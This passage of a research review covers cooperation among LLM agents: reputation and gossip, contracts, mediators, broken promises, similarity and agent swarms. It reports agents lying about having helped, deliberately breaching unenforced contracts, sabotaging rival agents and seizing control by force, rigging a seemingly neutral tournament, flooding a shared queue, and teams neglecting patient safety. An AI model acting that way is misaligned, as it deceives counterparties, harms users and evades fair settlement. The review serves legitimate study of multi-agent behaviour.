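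Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN is robust to lying, but cooperation collapsed with three of the eight models. One Qwen agent reasoned that it could refuse to help in the first round and then claim it had helped, because others might not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. Everyone ended up poorer as a result. A marketplace that lets sellers answer their reviews could tempt them to lie in the same way.

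In the last of these tests, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0. When nobody explained the labels, cooperation fell to 20 per cent with o4-mini and 3 per cent with Kimi, but stayed at 99 per cent with GPT-4o Mini. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, four models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time, as much as with full messages or slightly more. The other four still cooperated less than with full messages. For example, Llama's rate was 81 per cent instead of 94, and Qwen's was 36 instead of 69.

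Zhu and colleagues conclude that labels cannot replace language, but their evidence is weak because the remaining gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The results show more clearly that a signal needs an agreed meaning. The models learned the meanings of words such as "praise" and "criticism" in training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on this. A registry that explains its scores might therefore work nearly as well as open gossip, at least among the stronger models.

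### Reasoning models and chat models

In the donation game, selfish agents have a reason to help only if they weight a payoff one round later at least one-fifth as much as a payoff now. Zhu and colleagues tested weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. The table gives cooperation rates with gossip for five of the eight models.

| Model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 80 | 100 |
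| o4-mini | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The first two models cooperated when it benefited them and hardly ever when it did not, whereas GPT-4o Mini always cooperated. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning models follow their incentives, while some chat models cooperate even when it is against their interests. They present this as a correction to earlier work suggesting that better reasoning makes models less cooperative.

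The division between reasoning models and the others is not entirely neat. Kimi, which they class as a reasoning model, cooperated about half the time when cooperation was unprofitable. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the best comparison, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Reasoning reduced its cooperation from 27 per cent to zero at a weight of 0.1, but in the game with a known ending it defected either way. Most of the unprofitable cooperation in that game came from GPT-4o Mini and Llama, so it may reflect how developers trained those models more than a lack of reasoning.

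Cooperating against one's own interests is also not necessarily a failure. When the agents knew when the game would end, GPT-4o Mini agents earned 1.92 units per round out of a possible 2, while DeepSeek agents earned nothing. The GPT-4o Mini agents would lose out only if someone exploited them. Operators therefore face a trade-off. Where gossip is possible, an agent like GPT-4o Mini keeps helping agents like itself even when it knows the game will end, but it may be easier to exploit. An agent that calculates like o4-mini may stop helping when it learns its job is about to end.

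### Learning from reward alone

All these agents already understood what a reputation is. Could a program without that knowledge discover the value of reputation just by trying to earn more? Earlier attempts with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) mostly relied on outside help. Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) got cooperation only by adding either an internal bonus or agents with fixed strategies, and others redistributed or rescaled the rewards.

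Lin and colleagues used only the game's payoffs. To trace how an agent's conduct affects its later treatment, the learner builds models of the other agents by watching how they act and rate one another. In one test, the learner faced an agent that always defected and another that was more generous when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner therefore had to earn a good reputation and give the generous agent good ratings.

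When each pair could meet only once, the learner's payoff fell from 99 to 79 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. It still treated partners differently according to their reputations, but it gave them all the same rating. Without repeat meetings, a rating benefits the rater only through a long chain of other agents' decisions, which makes honest gossip harder to learn than good conduct. The other agents' rules were fixed throughout. An agent can therefore learn to fit into a society with a working reputation system, but it remains open whether a group of such learners could create one.

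### Deterring defection and choosing partners

Reputation can raise the rate of cooperation without making any agent behave better. Suppose ten of 20 agents always cooperate and ten always defect. If they meet at random, half of all choices are cooperative. If the cooperators then cut their ties to the defectors and the defectors find no other partners, every remaining choice is cooperative. The cooperators are better off, but the defectors would still cheat any agent that dealt with them.

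Both effects are possible in RepuNet. Its agents formed clusters with reputable partners and isolated defectors, so part of the rise in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have come from the choice of partners. That explanation is less likely for the electricity scheme, where each resident decided individually whether to join. Agents there must have changed their conduct, though the residents' conversations may also have persuaded some of them.

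In ALIGN's donation game, the program assigns partners, so agents cannot choose them. A donor can still use the log to decide whether its partner deserves help, but the known-ending test suggests that this was not enough to produce cooperation. Donors in that test could read the same kind of log, yet in six models they almost never helped. Deterrence seems to explain why these agents cooperated in the endless game, where their own records would affect how others treated them later.

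In other experiments, agents acted on records of past behaviour even though they had nothing to gain. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided agents into two groups with arbitrary names and showed them a history of how members had shared points. Each agent then made one-off decisions to keep points or give them away, so recipients could not repay the favour. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

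Chen also found a third way a record can affect cooperation: agents copied the conduct they had seen. With nearly all the models, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points when they had no history, but at most 2.8 after seeing a history of others giving points away. A log full of praise for helpful donors could encourage cooperation in the same way, even among agents that don't consider their own reputation.

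Comparing groups with and without a reputation system cannot separate all these effects. To isolate deterrence, researchers could show every donor the same records and tell only some of them that their own choice would be published. Milinski's experiment with two pseudonyms did something similar with people. Even if reputation deters defection, it may not be the best tool, since Tewolde and colleagues found contracts and mediators more effective.

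## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared in one experiment

Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models on the same dilemmas under repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in turn, which makes the effects of the four easier to compare. Most experiments on AI agents test a single arrangement with their own games, models and prompts, so it is hard to compare the effect of gossip in one with the effect of memory in another.

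### Six models in four dilemmas

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma and the three-player Public Goods Game with essentially the same payoffs as in the memory experiments. They also played a Trust Game in which the first player decides whether to invest and the second, without seeing that decision, decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. If the first doesn't invest, each gets 4, unless the second chose to share, in which case the first gets 6 and the second gets 2.

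Each agent had instructions to maximise its own total points. The prompts labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, so that agents would not recognise a famous game by its name. Every possible combination of models played each game three times, except in the reputation condition, where partners changed constantly.

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw their last three rounds together. Reputation used the same continuation probability, but each agent met a randomly chosen partner in every round. In the first-order version, the agent saw what its partner had done in the last three rounds. In the higher-order version, it also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done before that, and so on further back.

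The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and the program broke ties at random. A mediator was a short list of the actions it would play for each possible number of delegating players. A contract attached a payment to each action, either from or to the other players, and took effect only if everyone signed.

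The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. Zero is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, first-order | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
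| Reputation, higher-order | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediators | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models nearly always defected. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

Most of the lead that contracts have over mediators comes from the Public Goods Game. The two were level in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did better than either in the Trust Game. However, the Trust Game score measures only how often the first player invested, because the players' combined payoff is 20 whenever the first one invests, whether or not the second shares, and 8 otherwise. A population would therefore score 100 even if every first player invested and was cheated.

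One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. In the Public Goods Game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for each player as not contributing, whatever the others did. Mediators did worse than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best choice but still randomised, to "stay unpredictable".

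Average payoffs under contracts were high, but they also differed widely between models. In the Public Goods Game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everyone cooperates. Payments under these contracts cancel out when everyone takes the same action, so the differences arose in games where some players signed and then contributed while others did not. Claude's average varied greatly between the three repetitions, but its loss shows that an enforced contract does not protect a signatory that misjudges it.

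The ranking was quite different in the Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues added as a check. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so neither gains by deserting a partner who cooperates, and each needs only to be sure that the other will cooperate. Agents with first-order records averaged 4.96 of a possible 5 points, compared with 4.33 under contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. The models could evidently use records to coordinate, but they failed when they could also gain by exploiting a partner with a good record.

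### When better-scoring models spread

Users will presumably abandon models that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more become more common. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. If xᵢ is the share of model i and uᵢ is its average payoff against the current population, its share in the next step is

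xᵢ e^(0.1uᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(0.1uⱼ).

The denominator keeps the shares adding up to 1. The researchers ran the process for 1,000 steps. It only reweights payoffs already recorded for each combination of models, so no agent learns anything.

Suppose that half of a population always cooperates and half always defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors always earn 1 more, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 10 per cent in each step. After ten steps, the cooperators' share has fallen from 50 to 27 per cent. If the game instead repeats with δ = 0.8 and grim-trigger players replace the cooperators, they average 2 per round against each other and 0.8 against a defector, while defectors average 1.4 against them and 1 against each other. With half the population each, grim-trigger players average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, so the grim-trigger players' share grows, and their lead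 widens as defectors become rarer. If they had started with less than a quarter of the population, defectors would have taken over.

The actual models followed the same pattern. Without a mechanism, the final population achieved only 2 per cent of the possible gain, because GPT-4o's generosity caused it to die out early. With repetition the figure rose from 59 to 99 per cent, and with mediators and contracts it reached nearly 100. In one run of the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-best payoff and ended with the second-worst, after the partners it did well against had become rare.

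This is good evidence that the low score for repetition came from mixing incompatible models, but weaker evidence that cooperation would survive competition in a real market. The models started with equal shares, and the example shows how much the starting point can matter. The calculation also includes only six models, none built to exploit the survivors.

Tewolde and colleagues could not apply replicator dynamics to reputation, because the method needs a fixed payoff for each combination of models. Under reputation, what Claude earns from Qwen depends on the records both have built up with the other models, and those records would change if GPT-4o disappeared. The 32 and 23 per cent for reputation should therefore be compared with the 59 per cent for repetition before selection, not the 99 per cent after it, since selection might have raised the reputation figures as well.

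### Why good records earned so little trust

In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in all four dilemmas, but the agents often failed to start cooperating. In the first round, before anyone had a record, all models except the two Gemini models defected in 50 to 100 per cent of cases in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. This lowered their scores considerably, because each of the 15 rounds was weighted by its chance of taking place, which made the first round count for about a fifth of the total.

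Cooperation did not recover in later rounds. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Because a good record did not increase trust, cooperation had little chance to grow.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why. They expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of it, more than under any other arrangement. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but never under reputation.

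The mixed population probably made matters worse. Under repetition, an agent that defects at random damages only its own relationships, but under reputation, agents that refuse to help it can also get bad records, as happens with image scoring. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that a few uncooperative agents can undermine cooperation across the group in this way.

The agents did slightly worse with higher-order records than with first-order ones, even though higher-order records show whether a refusal was deserved. This difference is not well established. Most of it comes from the Trust Game, and when the researchers repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with other settings, higher-order records did better at two of the four. Either way, the models benefited little from the extra information, which the prompt presented as a deeply nested list.

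A longer expected future did not help either. With first-order records, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54 per cent at δ = 0.7 to 41 per cent at 0.8 and 32 per cent at 0.9, the opposite of what theory predicts. The scoring may account for some of this, because a lower δ gives more weight to early rounds. If cooperation declines as bad records accumulate, the score will be higher at a low δ even if the agents behave the same way.

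### How far the ranking can be trusted

The researchers ran each combination only three times, so the large differences between arrangements are more reliable than the results for particular models. Reputation did worse than repetition in all four social dilemmas, though not in the Stag Hunt. When the researchers varied δ and the number of visible rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation scored between 32 and 54 per cent, and repetition between 77 and 86. The main settings happened to give repetition and higher-order reputation their lowest scores, so the averages may understate both.

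Developers have since replaced all six models with newer ones. A later model might easily learn to reward a good record, which would raise scores under the reputation mechanism even if the mechanism itself stayed the same.

The conditions also favoured contracts and mediators. The program monitored every action, collected every payment and charged no fee, and no signatory could run out of money, so r = 1 and e = 0 in the earlier formula for a contract's minimum payment. Reputation had no comparable advantage. Its records were accurate, but agents could not explain a refusal, warn others or add their own judgements.

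*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) extends the comparison to a marketplace with several goods, adding sanctions, courts and attackers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in a market of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. It also reports that reasoning models in public goods games often avoided joining an institution that could punish them. Agents in CoopEval could also refuse to sign contracts or delegate to mediators, but they had no ongoing business that an institution might disrupt.

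### Why gossip worked and long histories did harm

Reputation achieved at most a third of the possible gain in this experiment, whereas public gossip in ALIGN produced cooperation rates of 60 to 100 per cent. The two experiments also differed in many other ways. The table lists both alongside the study of long histories, in which cooperation often fell as agents saw more of the past.

| | Records of moves | Public gossip | Long histories |
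|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Six models mixed | Copies of one model | Copies of one model |
| Partners | Change every round | Change every round | Stay the same |
| Chance or weight of the next round | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cost and benefit of helping | 1 and 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 and 5 | 1 and 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, multiplied by 100 |
| What agents see | Moves in the last 3 rounds | All public messages and their own experience | Moves in the last 0 to 80 rounds |
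| Further guidance | None | How to find an equilibrium, and a reflection step | Aim for long-run payoff |

Agents had more to lose in the gossip experiment, where refusing to help saved 1 but put nearly 5 at risk in the next round, compared with 1.6 at risk in the Prisoner's Dilemma with records. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight of the next round to 0.5, leaving only 2.5 at risk, o4-mini agents still helped 97 per cent of the time.

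The form of the information seems to matter more. A gossip message contains both an account of what happened and a judgement of it, whereas an agent given a list of moves must work out for itself whether a defection was justified. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with unexplained ones and zeros, cooperation among o4-mini agents fell to 20 per cent, close to the results with records of moves. Even with gossip, agents that refused to help tended to reason that they would never meet the recipient again, and overlooked that strangers would read about the refusal. Most reasoning models criticised defectors openly, while chat models mainly posted neutral comments. A system that requires a judgement may therefore supply some of the reasoning that agents otherwise omit.

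Populations of one model have a further advantage, since copies are likely to interpret a message or a move in the same way. How much ALIGN's success with gossip depends on this is uncertain, because no experiment has yet tested its gossip in the mixed population that Tewolde and colleagues used. Results with gossip also differ between games. In a second game, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning still cooperated fully, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated only 23 per cent of the time.

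The harm from long histories is easier to reconcile, because only Liu and colleagues tested them. They usually found the most cooperation when agents saw five rounds or fewer, and Tewolde and colleagues showed agents two to four. Both studies therefore found that a short memory of the same partner helps.

Their results differ more on how much it helps. In the Public Goods Game, copies of one model contributed 78 per cent of the time with two visible rounds, while the mixed groups achieved 33 per cent of the possible gain with three visible rounds. The mixed groups had to include models that defected at the start, and the scoring heavily penalised a slow start. A slow start hardly matters in a game of up to 500 equally weighted rounds.

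### Promises that nobody enforces

The contracts in CoopEval combined an agreement with automatic payment. Without the payment, the agreement would be what economists call cheap talk, which is communication that costs nothing and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk can still be informative if the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned, or if a good record makes the speaker credible. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma neither condition holds and defection remains dominant whatever the agents say, so Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of their comparison.

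In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. They gave each model a list of what every player, including itself, had publicly announced, and then asked for its private choice. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Most models' reasoning usually showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise.

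That figure overstates how untrustworthy the models are, because the researchers wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination, including many that no sensible group would agree on. For example, in one game, people enjoy going to a bar only if fewer than half of them go. If everyone has announced that they will stay at home, an agent that goes anyway benefits without harming anyone.

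In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own promises. In each of ten rounds, agents in groups of five wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The share of promises broken ranged from zero to 98.6 per cent and depended on the game as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but broke it 62 per cent of the time when one member had to volunteer for a task that reduced its own reward. Where agents broke their word most often, in more than 90 per cent of cases they had written down beforehand that they intended to.

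But an agent can break a promise without defecting. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others help pay for. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke their promises about 97 to 98 per cent of the time. The GPT agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2 each, the payoff when everyone defects. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned almost 3.

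Repeated meetings made some agents more honest. In the Public Goods Game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly every promise in the first round but at most 8 per cent by the end. They may not have contributed more, since an agent can also keep its word by announcing that it will contribute nothing. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds.

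Some agents rarely break promises because they rarely make promises they don't intend to keep. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of 143 explicit promises in another public goods game, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok deceived others in 0.9 per cent of cases but cooperated only 16 per cent of the time.

The closest test of a broken contract is Sajja and Zimmermann's *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026). They gave newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a catering contract with 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. They prompted the agents to maximise their own payoff, and nobody enforced the contract. The other party was a program that kept to the contract as long as the agent did. Agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model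 and its role.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it kept to the contract in 83 per cent of its turns but typically withheld the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything, another instance of the known last round problem. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches, and an analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate.

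The rate fell to between 3 and 13 per cent when the prompt told the agents not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same party again. Current models can therefore keep a promise without enforcement if their instructions give them a reason to. But suppliers earned substantially less when they kept their promises, so an operator has a reason to leave such instructions out. The other party usually can't check the operator's prompt, but with an enforced contract no one has to trust it.

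A language model can enforce contract terms that a program cannot read. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board on which each needed the other's coloured chips. In one version, an agent could promise to supply chips for its partner's later moves and then refuse. In others, the agents negotiated a contract before play. Either a program carried out the agreed terms, or a separate language model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. The researchers found that contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

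## What groups of AI agents do without lasting relationships

The agents in these games had their own payoffs to protect, so they needed contracts, records or repeated meetings to cooperate. Disposable swarms have none of these, but their agents often share a goal. These swarms can do impressive work, and their failures often have causes other than selfishness.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

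In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws. In one, agents each searched an assigned part of the code and had no contact with each other. In the other, 45 agents received the same prompt, covering 15 projects, and chose where to look. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

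With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm produced 27 million tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's output), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents. Much of this difference arose because Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core directories, while roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside them. If only flaws in the core code are counted, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis.

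An operator could let agents search anywhere without letting them communicate, so this freedom doesn't require cooperation. The forum may still have helped. Agents in the swarm built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. But the swarm differed from the independent agents in all three of its freedom, its forum and its peer review, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The swarm also found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

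This job gave agents little reason to remember one another. If one agent missed a bug, the others' finds were just as good, and the arbiter checked every claim. A computer can also check every line of a formal mathematical proof, so an agent can safely build on a result from an agent it knows nothing about. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general-purpose tools and a shared database. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the time at 30 hours. Dozens of agents running an earlier model had written the first formal proof of the theorem by September.

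### Memory outside the agents

A forum or database lets an agent that started a minute ago use what others learned hours earlier. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested the effect of a single shared entry. Sixteen agents each had one job to submit to either of two servers before a deadline. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

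An agent had to try A before any success could be recorded. In one test, the researchers invented earlier rounds to put 12 agents in the same position, with A working again but none of them aware of it. When they were not told that A might recover, two models tried it in none of 1,152 decisions. When told this and given a detailed status report, Claude Haiku 5.5 tried it 99 per cent of the time.

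In another test, the researchers had one agent succeed at A and then either showed or withheld the record of its success. Nine agents still had jobs to submit in the last round. Showing the record cut missed deadlines from 34 to 14 per cent with GPT-6 Luna and from 30 to 19 per cent with Haiku. None of the nine had to remember the successful agent or owe it anything.

But the record also sent too many of them to the same place. A could complete six jobs and B two, so if *m* agents chose A and *k* chose B, the group completed

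min(*m*, 6) + min(*k*, 2)

jobs. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight. With the record and the explanation in view, all nine Haiku agents chose A in every run, completing six jobs and leaving B idle. This wasn't selfishness. When the other eight choose A, an agent has a two-in-three chance of success if it joins them and is certain to succeed at B.

The researchers then gave each agent a number without explaining its purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and completed more jobs when each agent in a group had a different number than when all had the same one. An arbitrary label that distinguishes copies can therefore improve coordination even if no agent remembers it afterwards.

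A shared record is less reliable when its readers can't check the entries. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could identify the liar by comparing reports. When the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Remembering individuals can therefore help even within a single task. Shared records can also serve purposes that no operator intended. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews 2026 cases in which short-lived agents used them to help one another misbehave.

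### Agents that reason alike

Copies of one model may also cooperate because they are alike. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can work for selfish players in a single round. Each player submits a rule whose only input is a noisy measure of how different the two players' rules are. The simplest kind of rule is to cooperate if the measured difference is at most a threshold θ.

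Let the difference that each rule sees be |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each. If both players choose θ = 1, their agents always cooperate and get 2 each in the running game. Suppose the first player lowers its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. Its agent now helps with probability 1 − 2x, but the other agent also sees a larger difference and helps with probability 1 − x. The first player's expected payoff is

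1 − (1 − 2x) + 2(1 − x) = 2.

The first player would save exactly as much as it lost by lowering the threshold, so it has no reason to do so. If help were worth 3 to the recipient instead of 2, lowering the threshold would reduce the first player's payoff from 3 to 3 − x. Two players whose rules always defect are also in equilibrium, as in repeated play.

This mechanism requires a signal that changes when a player makes its rule less cooperative. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) consider agents that treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Suppose both agents intend to defect, and one considers helping instead. If the other would make the same switch with probability *s*, helping yields 2*s* on average and defecting yields 1, so helping is better when *s* > 1/2. In any donation game the condition is *s* > c/b, the same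 ratio that sets the thresholds for δ and *q*. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, but causal decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

Most of the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested behaved as if similar decision-making were a reason to cooperate. The prompt for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. The models mostly justified their choices by their own expected payoff and seldom mentioned the joint payoff.

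However, the source of the score made little difference to the models' behaviour. Gemini and Claude agents cooperated even when the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. An agent could therefore exploit them by falsely claiming to be similar. When the researchers calculated real scores from the models' answers to test questions, the agents achieved between 2 and 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, depending on the test and the scoring method. Kundu and colleagues place similarity among the three best mechanisms tested so far, but their ranking seems to compare these results with averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition, mediators and contracts were all about as effective as similarity at its best.

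Similar agents make the same choices, which can be bad ones. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at Anthropic, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all sent requests more often to try to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

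Being alike handicaps agents even more when they need to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), copies of each of 13 models played single-round games without communicating, knowing only that the other players ran the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Many pairs scored well above 0 in games that reward matching, but several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward choosing differently. The two strongest models did well in most two-player games, but the study did not test them in larger groups, where the other models' advantage mostly disappeared.

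### When agents build on each other's work

Unlike a search for flaws, a large software project is not easy to divide among agents. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of edits that somebody must merge.

A swarm of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and a swarm of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few of them. Their edits often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Swarms built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes, but the games built by all the swarms were bad.

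The agents all had the same goal, so conflicting interests cannot explain the abandoned edits. Most of the newer models avoided conflict by dividing up the files rather than by forming closer relationships between agents, and this lost much of the benefit of working together. Two other prompts, one prescribing types of team and the other appointing a chief executive to assign the work, made little difference.

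Agents with a common goal can also fail to share what they know. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Being able to send messages is therefore not enough if agents do not recognise which of their facts matter to the others.

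### How conflicts end

In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage.

The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and classified the outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unsettled. In successful truces, agents often apologised, undid the damage and asked for a human to intervene.

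Mythos 5 had a high truce rate, but in some episodes an agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. A truce that follows a lockout may come too late for anyone who was relying on the program.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program ran in each language. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program. Nobody enforced the agreement, and the losers had no history with the winner and no reputation to protect.

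Agents often broke the catering contract when doing so raised their payoff, but they had been instructed to maximise that payoff. The agents in the tournament had a task to complete and could see that continuing to fight would ruin it for everyone. Their truce therefore shows that agents can keep an unenforced promise, but it does not show that they will do so when breaking it is profitable. The losers also gave up what their own users had asked for. On Singh's account, an agent cannot release itself from a promise to its user just by making a deal with another agent.

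### Making one agent responsible

Even without conflicting instructions, a team can neglect something that every member would have done alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The agents' main task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below \$1,000.

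The two goals were incompatible. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them means treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = \$1,445

per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to favour, and teams favoured safety less than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict the size of the problem from a model's ability or from its behaviour when it works alone.

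Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each programmer had one part of the software to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and notice the missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice it.

The researchers then tried to make teams behave more like single agents. The table gives the average increase in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column gives the increase that remains after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

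| Arrangement | Gain | Gain not explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Named safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

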